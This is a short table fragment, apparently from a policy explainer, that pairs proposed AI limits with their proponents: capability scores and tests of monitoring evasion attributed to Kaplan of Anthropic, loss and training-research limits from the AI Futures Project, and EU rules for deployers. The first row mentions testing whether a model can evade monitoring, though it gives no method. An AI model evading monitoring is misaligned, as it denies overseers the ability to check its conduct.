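| Capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and AI's contribution to AI research | Kaplan, of Anthropic | Anthropic has an unreleased model that scores well above its best public one, so a limit near today's highest score would bind it. |
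| Limits on loss and on research into better training methods | Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project | A forecasting group that trains no frontier models. |
| Use | EU lawmakers | EU institutions that use high-risk systems count as deployers, and the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine them. |
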